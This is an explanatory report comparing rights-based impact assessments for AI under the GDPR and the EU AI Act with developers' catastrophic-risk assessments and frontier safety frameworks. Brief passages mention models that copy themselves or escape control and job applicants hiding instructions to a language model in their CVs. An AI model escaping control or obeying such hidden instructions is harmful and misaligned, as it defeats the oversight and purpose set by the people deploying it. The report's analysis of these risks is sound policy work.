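# Impact assessments for AI systems and how they compare with catastrophic-risk assessment

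## Two kinds of assessment and the terms they use

An impact assessment is a documented study, made before an activity starts, of whom the activity may harm, how badly, and what the people in charge will do about it. Governments first required these studies for projects that might damage the environment. Data protection and AI laws now require them for computer systems that sort, score or make decisions about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from certain organisations that use sensitive AI systems. Canada and some other jurisdictions require an algorithmic impact assessment for automated decision systems, whether or not personal data is the main concern. In each of these, the assessor examines how one system or one use may affect people's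 rights and interests, and the term "rights-based assessment" covers them all.

A catastrophic-risk assessment instead examines whether a highly capable AI model could contribute to mass death, very large damage or a loss of human control. The company that develops the model carries out the assessment. Companies began doing these assessments voluntarily in 2023, and statutes have followed since 2025. Some critics of rights-based assessment argue that it misses society-wide and catastrophic consequences. If they are right, the gap is wide, because far more organisations use AI than develop the most capable models.

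### How an impact assessment works

Laws and templates differ in wording, but the sequence of steps is much the same everywhere. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, ties it to general risk management and to ISO 31000, the international standard on that subject. Under the standard an organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies and analyses the risks, evaluates them, and then treats them. One of Mantelero's examples is a public authority that plans an AI chatbot to give people online information about family law. Its assessment would run roughly like this:

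1. Screening. The authority checks whether the law calls for an assessment at all. Most assessment laws apply only above some level of risk, so a wrong answer here ends the process before it begins.
2. Description. The authority sets out what the chatbot does, what data it uses, who will use it and in what setting. Mantelero would also have it explain why it needs AI for the job. Canada's questionnaire has an item on what would happen without the system.
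3. Identifying harms. The assessor names the groups at risk and the ways the system could hurt them. For the chatbot, Mantelero points to wrong or incomplete information.
4. Rating. The assessor estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. A parent who misses a court deadline on bad advice loses more than one who has to phone the office the next day.
5. Safeguards. The authority picks measures against each harm, such as a handover to a human clerk.
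6. Residual risk. The assessor rates the harms again with the safeguards in place. Some risk usually remains, and the authority can plan remedies for it, compensation for instance.
7. Decision. A responsible person approves the system, sends it back for changes or drops it.
8. Review. The authority repeats the exercise when the technology or its setting changes.

Mantelero argues that the fifth step requires evidence that the measures lower the risk. An assessment that only describes rights in general terms and lists some measures alongside them does not provide it. Mantelero also considers questionnaires useful for scoping, but not a substitute for expert judgment of the context.

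The fourth step depends on what "risk" means. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 1-in-100 chance of harming 100 people and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of harming 1,000,000 people are then equal risks, with one expected victim each. But the definition does not require multiplication, and many templates use a grid with a few levels of likelihood and severity. A grid can rate the two cases very differently, and an assessor who discards everything in the "very unlikely" row will never discuss the possible harm to 1,000,000 people.

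There is also disagreement about how to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable. In a pure risk-benefit assessment, all interests, including economic ones, have the same standing, and a large enough benefit can justify a high remaining risk. Mantelero reads the AI Act as generally accepting this approach, as safety law for hazardous industries does. For fundamental rights, however, Mantelero argues that a system's usefulness alone does not make a high risk acceptable. Restrictions on a right must be necessary and proportionate to some competing interest.

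Impact assessment serves accountability as well as prediction. *Assembling Accountability*, a Data & Society study of impact assessment across several fields, values the method for linking a description of harms to a way of determining who must remedy them. The study also warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics, which can leave the people harmed with no way to contest the harm.

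The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 was the first to institutionalize impact assessment, according to *IA Law, Policies, and Practice*, a guide from the field's international association, IAIA. The United States required environmental impact statements for major projects from 1970. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, describes the privacy version as a systematic evaluation of a project's potential effects on privacy. Clarke dates its spread to the mid-1990s and counts the environmental statement among its forerunners. New York's Public Service Commission was an early adopter and introduced a requirement in 1991, according to EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, made a data protection version compulsory for high-risk processing across the EU. Also in 2018, Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute proposed algorithmic impact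 assessments. They modeled these on environmental statements, as *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) explains. The most recent version is the FRIA, which the European Parliament succeeded in adding to the AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, also traces the FRIA to the UN's principles on business and human rights.

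### How a catastrophic-risk assessment works

Catastrophic-risk assessment, the newer kind, developed inside AI companies. Companies set it out in safety frameworks, which go by many names and contain a developer's rules for testing its models and acting on the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies as of December 2025. Companies revise them often. The references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) include a July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and an October 2026 version of Meta's, which now has a new title.

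California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, turned the practice into law by requiring large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly the same text. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the list. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

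An assessor of this kind works backwards from a possible disaster. In Google DeepMind's framework, which METR excerpts, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need for each. That set becomes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve policies METR covers contain such thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

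The developer next tests the model's abilities. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer makes the response already specified in the framework, such as tightening security or halting release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these rules if-then commitments. After adding safeguards, the developer commonly analyses the residual risk or writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. These commitments were already relevant in 2025, when several developers announced either that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that the models had crossed a threshold.

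Much of this matches the eight steps above. Catastrophic-risk assessors also identify harms, choose safeguards, judge what risk remains and decide whether to proceed. But they start with the model, which the developer can examine before release, rather than with its uses. A developer cannot list the uses of a model that thousands of other organisations will build into their own products. Nobody would submit the worst uses, such as releasing a pathogen, for assessment. Loss of control may not involve any user's purpose.

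The drawback of this approach is that an ability is only a proxy for harm. If a model could help make a weapon, the likelihood of harm still depends on how many people would try and whether they could manage the steps the model cannot help with. A threshold fixes the severity in advance but leaves much of the likelihood to judgment. Testing before release also has limits. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* states that the full range of a model's capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market.

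Legislators who need a clear threshold have used computing power as a stand-in for ability, though it is a less direct measure of harm than ability is. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in a model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) presents this figure alongside the companies' capability thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar, Chayes and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

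### Who has to assess what

To see how the legal roles fit together, suppose one company trains a large language model, a software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

The language model is a general-purpose AI model because it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into many systems. Under the AI Act, the company that trained the model is its provider, and the software firm is the provider of the hiring system, because each developed its product and put it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the GDPR, the employer is normally also the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the applicants' personal data.

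Controllers are responsible for DPIAs, certain deployers for FRIAs, and the developers of the most capable models for assessments of systemic or catastrophic risk. The employer therefore knows the use well but the model poorly, and the reverse is true of the company that trained the model.

### High-risk, systemic and catastrophic

These three words are closer to separate classifications, though they sound like points on one scale. A good deal of confusion in the debate comes from treating one as another.

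In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for. Under *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it serves a use on the Act's list, such as hiring or credit, with some exceptions for minor tasks, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. The category covers both a tool that ranks job applicants and a safety component in an electricity grid, so it does not measure the size of the possible harm. General-purpose systems can also be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed uses. A bare exclusion in the terms of service would not change that. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind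 courts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

The GDPR also uses the term "high risk", but it has no list of high-risk AI uses. Instead, the controller has to judge whether its handling of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models. It means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market or on matters such as public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale as other firms build on the model. The examples in the Act's *Recital 110* include weapons development, models that copy themselves, disinformation, discrimination and harm to privacy. Some of these risks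 can arise without a frontier model. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, counts bias in widely used models as a systemic risk, whatever the models' capabilities, because so many people encounter it. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate regime, uses the same term for the society-wide effects of large online platforms.

"Catastrophic" refers to the size of the outcome. The AI Act's definitions don't include the term, but the American statutes define it with minimum figures for casualties and damage. Catastrophic risks from general-purpose models mostly fall inside the systemic category, which is much wider. For example, a biased chatbot with a hundred million users could pose a systemic risk without killing anyone. A specialised tool for designing proteins might contribute to a catastrophe and still fall outside the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, because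 it is not a general-purpose model.

Because of this distinction, evidence that rights-based assessors overlook disinformation would support the part of the critics' claim about systemic consequences but would not settle the part about catastrophe.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | What an organisation must assess | Whether it does so, or does it well |
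| One system taken through each assessment | Where duties overlap and which harms fall between them | How often such cases arise |
| Theoretical argument | Whether a method could cope with rare, extreme outcomes | Whether assessors would apply it sensibly |
| Published assessments | What assessors wrote down | What unpublished assessments contain |
| Surveys and interviews | How assessors work and what they find hard | Whether their accounts match their documents |
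| Controlled tests | Whether a method changes what assessors notice, or what a model can do under set conditions | How either performs outside the test |
| Enforcement cases and incidents | Failures that came to light | Harms that a good assessment prevented |

Some participants in the drafting of the AI Act argued that the FRIA was superfluous because the GDPR's DPIA already covered rights beyond data protection. Mantelero responds that, in practice, assessors who carry out DPIAs pay minimal attention to those other rights and usually do not analyze them well.

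## What data protection law requires: the GDPR's impact assessment

The wording of the GDPR determines whether a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must cover rights beyond data protection. Article 35 sets out when a controller must carry out a DPIA and what the DPIA must contain, and Article 36 sets out when the controller must take the result to the regulator. Both articles are short, and most of the practical detail comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators issued in 2017 (WP 248) and a template they drafted in 2026.

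### When a controller needs a DPIA

Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. Processing is almost anything an organisation can do with that information, from collecting it to deleting it. A DPIA is compulsory when a type of processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must decide whether this is the case before the processing starts, considering the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Article 35 singles out the use of new technologies. One DPIA can cover several similar operations.

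The trigger is somewhat circular, since a controller has to estimate the risk to find out whether it must assess the risk. Article 35 removes part of the difficulty by naming three cases that always need a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or political opinions
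- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

An employer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants and interviews those at the top will normally need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), even if a recruiter makes the final choice. National regulators must also publish lists of other types of data processing that need one, and they may list types that don't.

For everything else there is WP 248. Its authors were the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. They set out nine criteria:

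1. evaluating or scoring people
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. large scale
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people, including anyone in a weak position towards the controller
8. innovative use of technology
9. processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

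As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria needs a DPIA, though one can be enough. A controller that decides against a DPIA for processing that meets two should write down why. The hiring tool meets at least three criteria, because it scores people, uses new technology and affects applicants who can hardly refuse. An assistant that helps office staff reword their letters might meet only the innovation criterion and not need a DPIA.

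The guidelines include that criterion because the personal and social consequences of a new technology may be unknown. Critics of rights-based assessment tend to overlook this precautionary reasoning. But none of the nine criteria concerns how much damage someone could do by misusing a system.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 35 requires the controller, at a minimum, to describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms, and set out the measures it will take against those risks.

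The controller must also seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. This is an independent adviser that public bodies and some companies must appoint. The controller can reject the advice, but under the guidelines it should record its reasons. It must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". That duty is weak, because the controller decides what is appropriate and may limit consultation to protect its commercial interests or the security of the processing.

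The controller has to review the processing against the DPIA at least when the risk changes. The guidelines recommend regular reassessment as good practice. This matters for AI systems because a supplier can replace the underlying model without changing the system's purpose.

A controller that fails in these duties risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

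### When the regulator becomes involved

Most DPIAs never reach a regulator. Under the guidelines' reading of Article 36, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing only if the risk would still be high after its planned safeguards. The article itself requires consultation if the DPIA shows that the processing would result in a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, that would cover nearly every DPIA, because controllers only have to write one when the risk is high to begin with. But the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, point to the narrower reading that the guidelines adopt.

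If the regulator believes the processing would break the law, for instance because the controller has overlooked a risk, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks for complex cases if it tells the controller within a month of the request, and it can pause these periods while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, which range from a warning to a permanent ban on the processing. If the regulator does not respond in time, Recital 94 says it can still intervene later, including by prohibiting the processing. Member states may also require controllers to consult the regulator, or get its prior authorisation, when they process data for tasks in the public interest, such as social protection and public health.

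The process is weak because the controller's own rating of its residual risk decides whether it must consult anyone. A controller that rates this risk as medium has no duty to do so. Regulators can correct such ratings afterwards. According to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35.

### The 2026 template, field by field

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is the regulators' first common form for the whole EU, and its use is voluntary. The board adopted it on 10 March 2026 and took comments until 9 June. According to the EDPB's accompanying announcement, *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), all national regulators will afterwards take steps to adopt it, either as their only template or as a "meta-template" with which they align their own. As of early December 2026, the board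 appears not to have published a final version.

| Part of the template | What the controller records |
|---|---|
| 0. Overview | The controllers, and the processors that handle data for them; the name of the processing and its planned dates; who carried out the DPIA, why, what they left out of it, and whether they will publish it |
| 1. Description | Each item of personal data; the purposes and any secondary uses; the nature, scope and context; each stage from collection to deletion; the equipment, software and other assets involved; codes of conduct |
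| 2. Analysis | The legal basis for each purpose; the exception that permits any use of sensitive data; why each item is needed and for how long; data quality; measures for the GDPR's principles, people's rights, consent, processors, foreign transfers, design and security |
| 3. Necessity and proportionality | Threats from the processing as designed; whether it is effective and the least intrusive option; whether its benefits justify its impacts |
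| 4. Risk | Threats from faults, misuse and attacks; the method of rating; the likelihood, severity and level of each risk; extra measures; the residual risk; a plan for carrying the measures out |
| 5. Interested parties | The data protection officer's advice and what the controller did about it; the views of data subjects, or why it did not obtain them |
| 6. Decision | Abandon the processing, consult the regulator, approve it, or approve it on conditions |

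The controller also marks each measure as planned, partially implemented or implemented. Under the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a measure counts as implemented only if it operates in the live environment and there is evidence that it works. This requirement is close to Mantelero's demand for proof that safeguards lower the risk.

#### Describing an AI system

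The template has no field specific to AI or training data. The EDPB's explainer lists models as examples of supporting assets, alongside servers, laptops and data centres. An assessor therefore has to describe an AI system across several fields, and which field each part belongs in depends on who does what with whose data.

Suppose the employer gives its own past hiring records to the software firm to tune the ranking tool. Those records are personal data, so the employer has to list them in part 1. Tuning is a separate purpose, or a secondary use if the employer collected the records for something else. Either way, it needs its own legal basis and retention period in part 2. The employer also has to list the software firm in part 0 as a processor for this work.

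The role of the underlying language model's developer is harder to classify. If the developer also runs the model and applicants' CVs pass through its servers, it is a sub-processor, and the employer must describe what happens to the CVs. If the software firm runs a copy of the model on its own machines, the developer receives no applicant data and is not part of the chain of controllers and processors. In both cases, the processing of the model's training text was someone else's, and the employer can fill in every field by naming the model as an asset without describing its training data.

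Other regulatory guidance narrows that gap a little. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB wrote that an organisation deploying a model should carry out an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The employer would learn little from that check about what else the model can do.

Test results also have no obvious place. An error rate for the ranking model fits better in the necessity field, where, according to the explainer, the controller analyses whether the processing "demonstrably works as intended" and provides evidence. It does not quite belong in the data quality field, which concerns the applicants' data.

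#### Rating the risks

Part 3 of the template covers threats that exist when everything works as designed, such as a ranking tool designed to mark down applicants for career breaks, and part 4 covers threats that arise when something goes wrong, such as a leak of the applicants' files. The distinction is useful for AI because security-minded assessors can easily fill a risk register with hackers and lost laptops and never ask whether the system should do its job at all.

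Controllers then put both sets of threats into one table of risks. They may use any method, but according to the explainer, the usual formula is likelihood multiplied by severity, typically on a scale of two to five levels. They can adjust the result for "modulating factors" such as a very large number of data subjects.

If likelihood and severity are each scored from 1 to 5 and multiplied, an almost impossible event with the worst consequences scores 5, the same as a near-certain nuisance. A controller that accepts everything below 8 would accept both. In a footnote to the template, the EDPB says that a risk may be unacceptable, however unlikely the event, if the consequences for data subjects could be extremely serious. This is direct evidence that rights-based assessment can account for rare, extreme outcomes. The footnote does not require controllers to reject such risks, though, and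 it covers only consequences for data subjects.

### How far the duty reaches

#### Personal data and the controller

The GDPR requires a DPIA only for the processing of personal data. A system that balances an electricity grid using meter readings from substations can black out a city, but it doesn't need a DPIA if it processes no data about identifiable people.

The GDPR usually applies to large language models because their training text contains a great deal of information about real people. A developer that trains a model on such text is a controller for that processing and meets at least the DPIA criteria on scale and innovation. Its DPIA would have to cover, for example, the risk that the model repeats someone's address or invents a criminal record for them. But the risk that the model could help somebody make a pathogen is hard to call a risk of processing personal data, because it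 would remain even if the developer removed every name from the training data.

The duty also falls on the controller alone. A processor must assist with the controller's DPIA, but a firm that sells software and never handles the buyer's data has no such obligation. The guidelines suggest that a supplier can assess its own product and each buyer can draw on that work in its own DPIA, but they do not require the supplier to do this. An employer may therefore have to rate the risks of a model it knows only from sales material.

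#### The dispute over "rights and freedoms"

Article 35 refers to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. On a narrow reading, these are rights to privacy and data protection. The same sentence calls for an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data", and most of the template's fields concern GDPR compliance.

The texts strongly support the contrary reading, that the phrase covers every fundamental right and, with them, physical and social harm. Under Article 1, the GDPR's purpose is to protect fundamental rights and freedoms, in particular data protection. Recital 75 refers to physical, material and non-material damage, including discrimination, financial loss and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". According to WP 248, the phrase primarily concerns data protection and privacy but may also involve freedom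 of speech, thought and movement, the prohibition of discrimination, and liberty. The guidelines also give a threat to data subjects' lives as an example of a consequence that could make a residual risk unacceptably high. The EDPB's 2026 explainer repeats the reference to physical damage.

The broad reading is right about the kinds of harm a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first must consider that a wrong ranking could kill someone. A company whose chatbot stores intimate conversations should consider what its replies might lead a distressed user to do. An assessor who treats such harms as outside the scope of a DPIA has misread the law, so Mantelero's complaint about neglected rights concerns how DPIAs are done in practice.

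The broad reading does much less to widen the range of people whose harm is considered. Article 35 first refers to natural persons, but the risk assessment it requires concerns the rights and freedoms of data subjects. "Other persons concerned" appear only in the clause on safeguards, which requires the controller to take their rights and legitimate interests into account. This leaves assessors some room to consider harm to bystanders. A careful assessor of a system that predicts violence would surely think about the potential victims as well as the people it scores. But the template has no row for potential victims, and its tables of threats and risks all refer to data subjects.

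The impact assessment also does not treat harm to society separately. The "social disadvantage" in Recital 75 is one suffered by a person. Assessors can add up many people's losses and raise the rating based on the number affected, but they have to count damage to an election or to public trust as harm to particular individuals.

The template's proportionality field is oddly asymmetric because it has a place for collective benefits but not for collective harms. According to the explainer, the controller should discuss the benefits of the processing for the data subject, for its own organisation "and collectively", and weigh them against the disadvantages for individuals' rights and freedoms. A city that wants to analyse video of a public square can therefore count safer streets as a collective benefit, but it has no matching place to record the collective harm of people staying away from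 protests. It could still record the effect on each person's freedom of assembly.

A DPIA can therefore cover deaths, in principle a great many, if they result from the processing of personal data. Most of the scenarios in catastrophic-risk assessment, such as weapons development or a model that escapes control, do not meet that condition, however broadly one reads "rights and freedoms".

#### No general duty to publish

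The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs. The guidelines encourage them to release at least a summary, and the template has a box for stating whether they intend to publish. The explainer says publication "may be a good practice" but warns against disclosing sensitive information, such as security details. A regulator can demand a DPIA, but job applicants rejected by a hiring tool have no general right to see it. The lack of a publication requirement also makes it difficult for outsiders to study the quality of DPIAs.

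### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The AI part is already law, but the part that amends the GDPR is still pending. Member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October 2026 without adopting it, then agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

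The main change for DPIAs would be centralisation. The EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of operations that do and don't need a DPIA, along with a common template and methodology. The Commission and the Council differ over who would decide their final content. Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would submit drafts that the Commission could alter before making them binding. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the common documents but were concerned about the power to modify them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Under the Council's draft position of June 2026, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EDPB would establish and publish the documents itself. The Commission could then adopt the template as the EDPB had established it.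 Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's compromise more generally for delivering less reform while strengthening the EDPB.

Under the June draft, the EDPB would have nine months from the date the law applies to produce the documents, and national lists would stay valid in the meantime. The EDPB would then review the documents at least every three years. Coverage of the October agreement focuses on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, so the June wording is a good but not certain guide to the final position on Article 35.

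The draft does not change the high-risk trigger, the three compulsory cases, the four required contents or Article 36, and it adds no duty to publish. The common methodology could still be important, because controllers now choose how to weigh rare disasters against frequent minor harms. An EU-wide method could make the template's footnote on extreme severity standard practice, or leave it out.

Two further amendments would affect who must carry out a DPIA and who must consider the issues it covers. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition. But the June draft adds an article under which pseudonymised data, where a code replaces a person's name, might not count as identifiable for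 a recipient who cannot trace the code. A developer that trains a model on coded hospital records might then have no personal data and need no DPIA. The draft would also extend to processors the duty to build in data protection from the design stage, with particular regard to the DPIA lists.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects in February 2027.

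## What the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, the duty to assess a system depends on whether it is high-risk, not on whether it processes personal data. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks during design and after sale. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using the system. Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026.

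### The provider's risk management

The provider must repeat the Article 9 process throughout the system's life. It identifies and estimates the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and updates this assessment with what it learns from monitoring the system in use. It must then remove the risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall.

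The process covers a system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider defines the purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Misuse is foreseeable if it may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants should expect some recruiters to reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications, and some applicants to hide instructions to the language model in their CVs. It is much less clear that the firm must consider a criminal who gets the underlying model to write malware.

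Article 9 also leaves out any risk that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose ten competing hiring tools, trained on similar data, all reject the same people, who then cannot find work anywhere. Each provider can test its own tool for bias, but none can fix the combined effect alone.

The harms that the Act requires firms to consider can be very large. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists public health and public safety among the interests the Act protects, along with democracy, the rule of law and the environment. A firm that sells an AI safety component for a city's water supply therefore has to consider a fault that could poison thousands of people.

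The provider of a hiring tool may know little about the language model inside it. Article 25 requires the model's supplier to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Providers do not yet have a settled European standard for AI risk management. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), drafters finished a draft of the standard, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry. The draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

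### Which deployers need a FRIA

Public bodies need a FRIA for any high-risk use on the Act's list except critical infrastructure, and so do private organisations that provide public services such as education, healthcare or housing. Other private deployers need one only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with the hiring tool must therefore carry out a FRIA, while a supermarket chain using the same tool does not have to.

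Article 27 also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products or parts of them. For example, a public hospital does not need a FRIA for software that analyzes X-rays if the software is high-risk only as a medical device, but it needs one for a system that prioritizes emergency patients, because emergency triage is on the list of uses.

The deployer must complete the FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. If the deployer later considers any of the required information out of date, it must update that information.

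### The six items

Article 27 lists what the assessment must contain. The right-hand column shows what the city council might write about its hiring tool.

| Item | What the deployer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The tool ranks applications for office jobs, and a recruiter reads the top 30 |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | In every recruitment round for two years |
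| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in this context | Applicants, particularly older people, disabled people and those with career breaks |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm likely to have an impact on them, given the provider's information | The tool gives lower scores to people who took time off to care for a relative |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, following the instructions for use | A trained recruiter also reads a random sample of low-ranked applications |
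| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The council suspends the tool and reconsiders the rejected applicants |

Items (c) and (d) cover more people than the GDPR's risk assessment does, because the affected groups need not be data subjects. The FRIA for a system that predicts violence should therefore cover potential victims too.

However, both items use the word "likely". Read literally, this lets a deployer leave out a terrible but improbable harm. On a more generous reading, "likely" describes the effect on people if something goes wrong. The Act's definition of risk supports this reading because it combines probability with severity. Article 27 does not settle the question, and it has no equivalent of the EDPB template's footnote on very unlikely but extremely serious consequences.

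Item (f) covers measures to take once a risk has materialised, which is odd for an assessment made in advance. Only the oversight in item (e) is clearly preventive. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants the Commission to stress that the main purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations. It also recommends that FRIAs cover collective and societal harms, and that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. Article 27 does not require such expertise.

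The European Parliament originally wanted a stronger assessment. Its June 2023 version required a detailed plan for mitigating harms and an account of specific risks to marginalised people, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*. It would also have applied to private deployers generally and barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a way to mitigate its risks. The final Article 27 does not include that last rule, so a deployer can describe a serious risk accurately, submit the form and use the system unless another law prohibits it. The Act recommends consulting the affected groups but does not require it.

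### Notification, publication and fines

The deployer must report the results to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on the market, and send it the completed template. This does not apply to systems that an authority has allowed onto the market urgently, for instance to protect public security or people's lives. Every other FRIA should therefore reach an authority, unlike most data protection impact assessments (DPIAs).

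The deployer does not need the authority's approval for the FRIA and does not have to wait for a reply. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. That is fair, but under the amended Article 77, an equality body or another authority that enforces fundamental rights can obtain the documents through the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its work.

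Public authorities must enter a summary of the findings of their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in an EU database, most of which is open to everyone. Banks and insurers do not have to submit a summary, and neither do police, migration and border authorities, which register their systems in a closed section of the database.

A provider that breaches its duties, including the risk management requirements in Article 9, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act's list of breaches that carry this fine includes deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so the penalty for skipping a FRIA will mostly depend on national law. However, the 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office fine operators under its direct supervision for breaching any applicable provision.

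### How the FRIA fits with a DPIA

The city council will usually need both a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because ranking applicants involves personal data. The original Article 27 provided that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA where the DPIA already met some of the obligations, which left it unclear whether the deployer could omit those parts from the FRIA. Under the new wording, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* prints the new wording followed by the old.

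The change lets the council reuse its account of the recruitment process and the applicants' data, but the council still has to cover all six items. A DPIA that never considered non-discrimination will not help with item (d).

Some organisations already combine the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). DPD en xarxa's Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* starts with a shared description of the project and the AI system, then has separate sections on whether the organisation needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.

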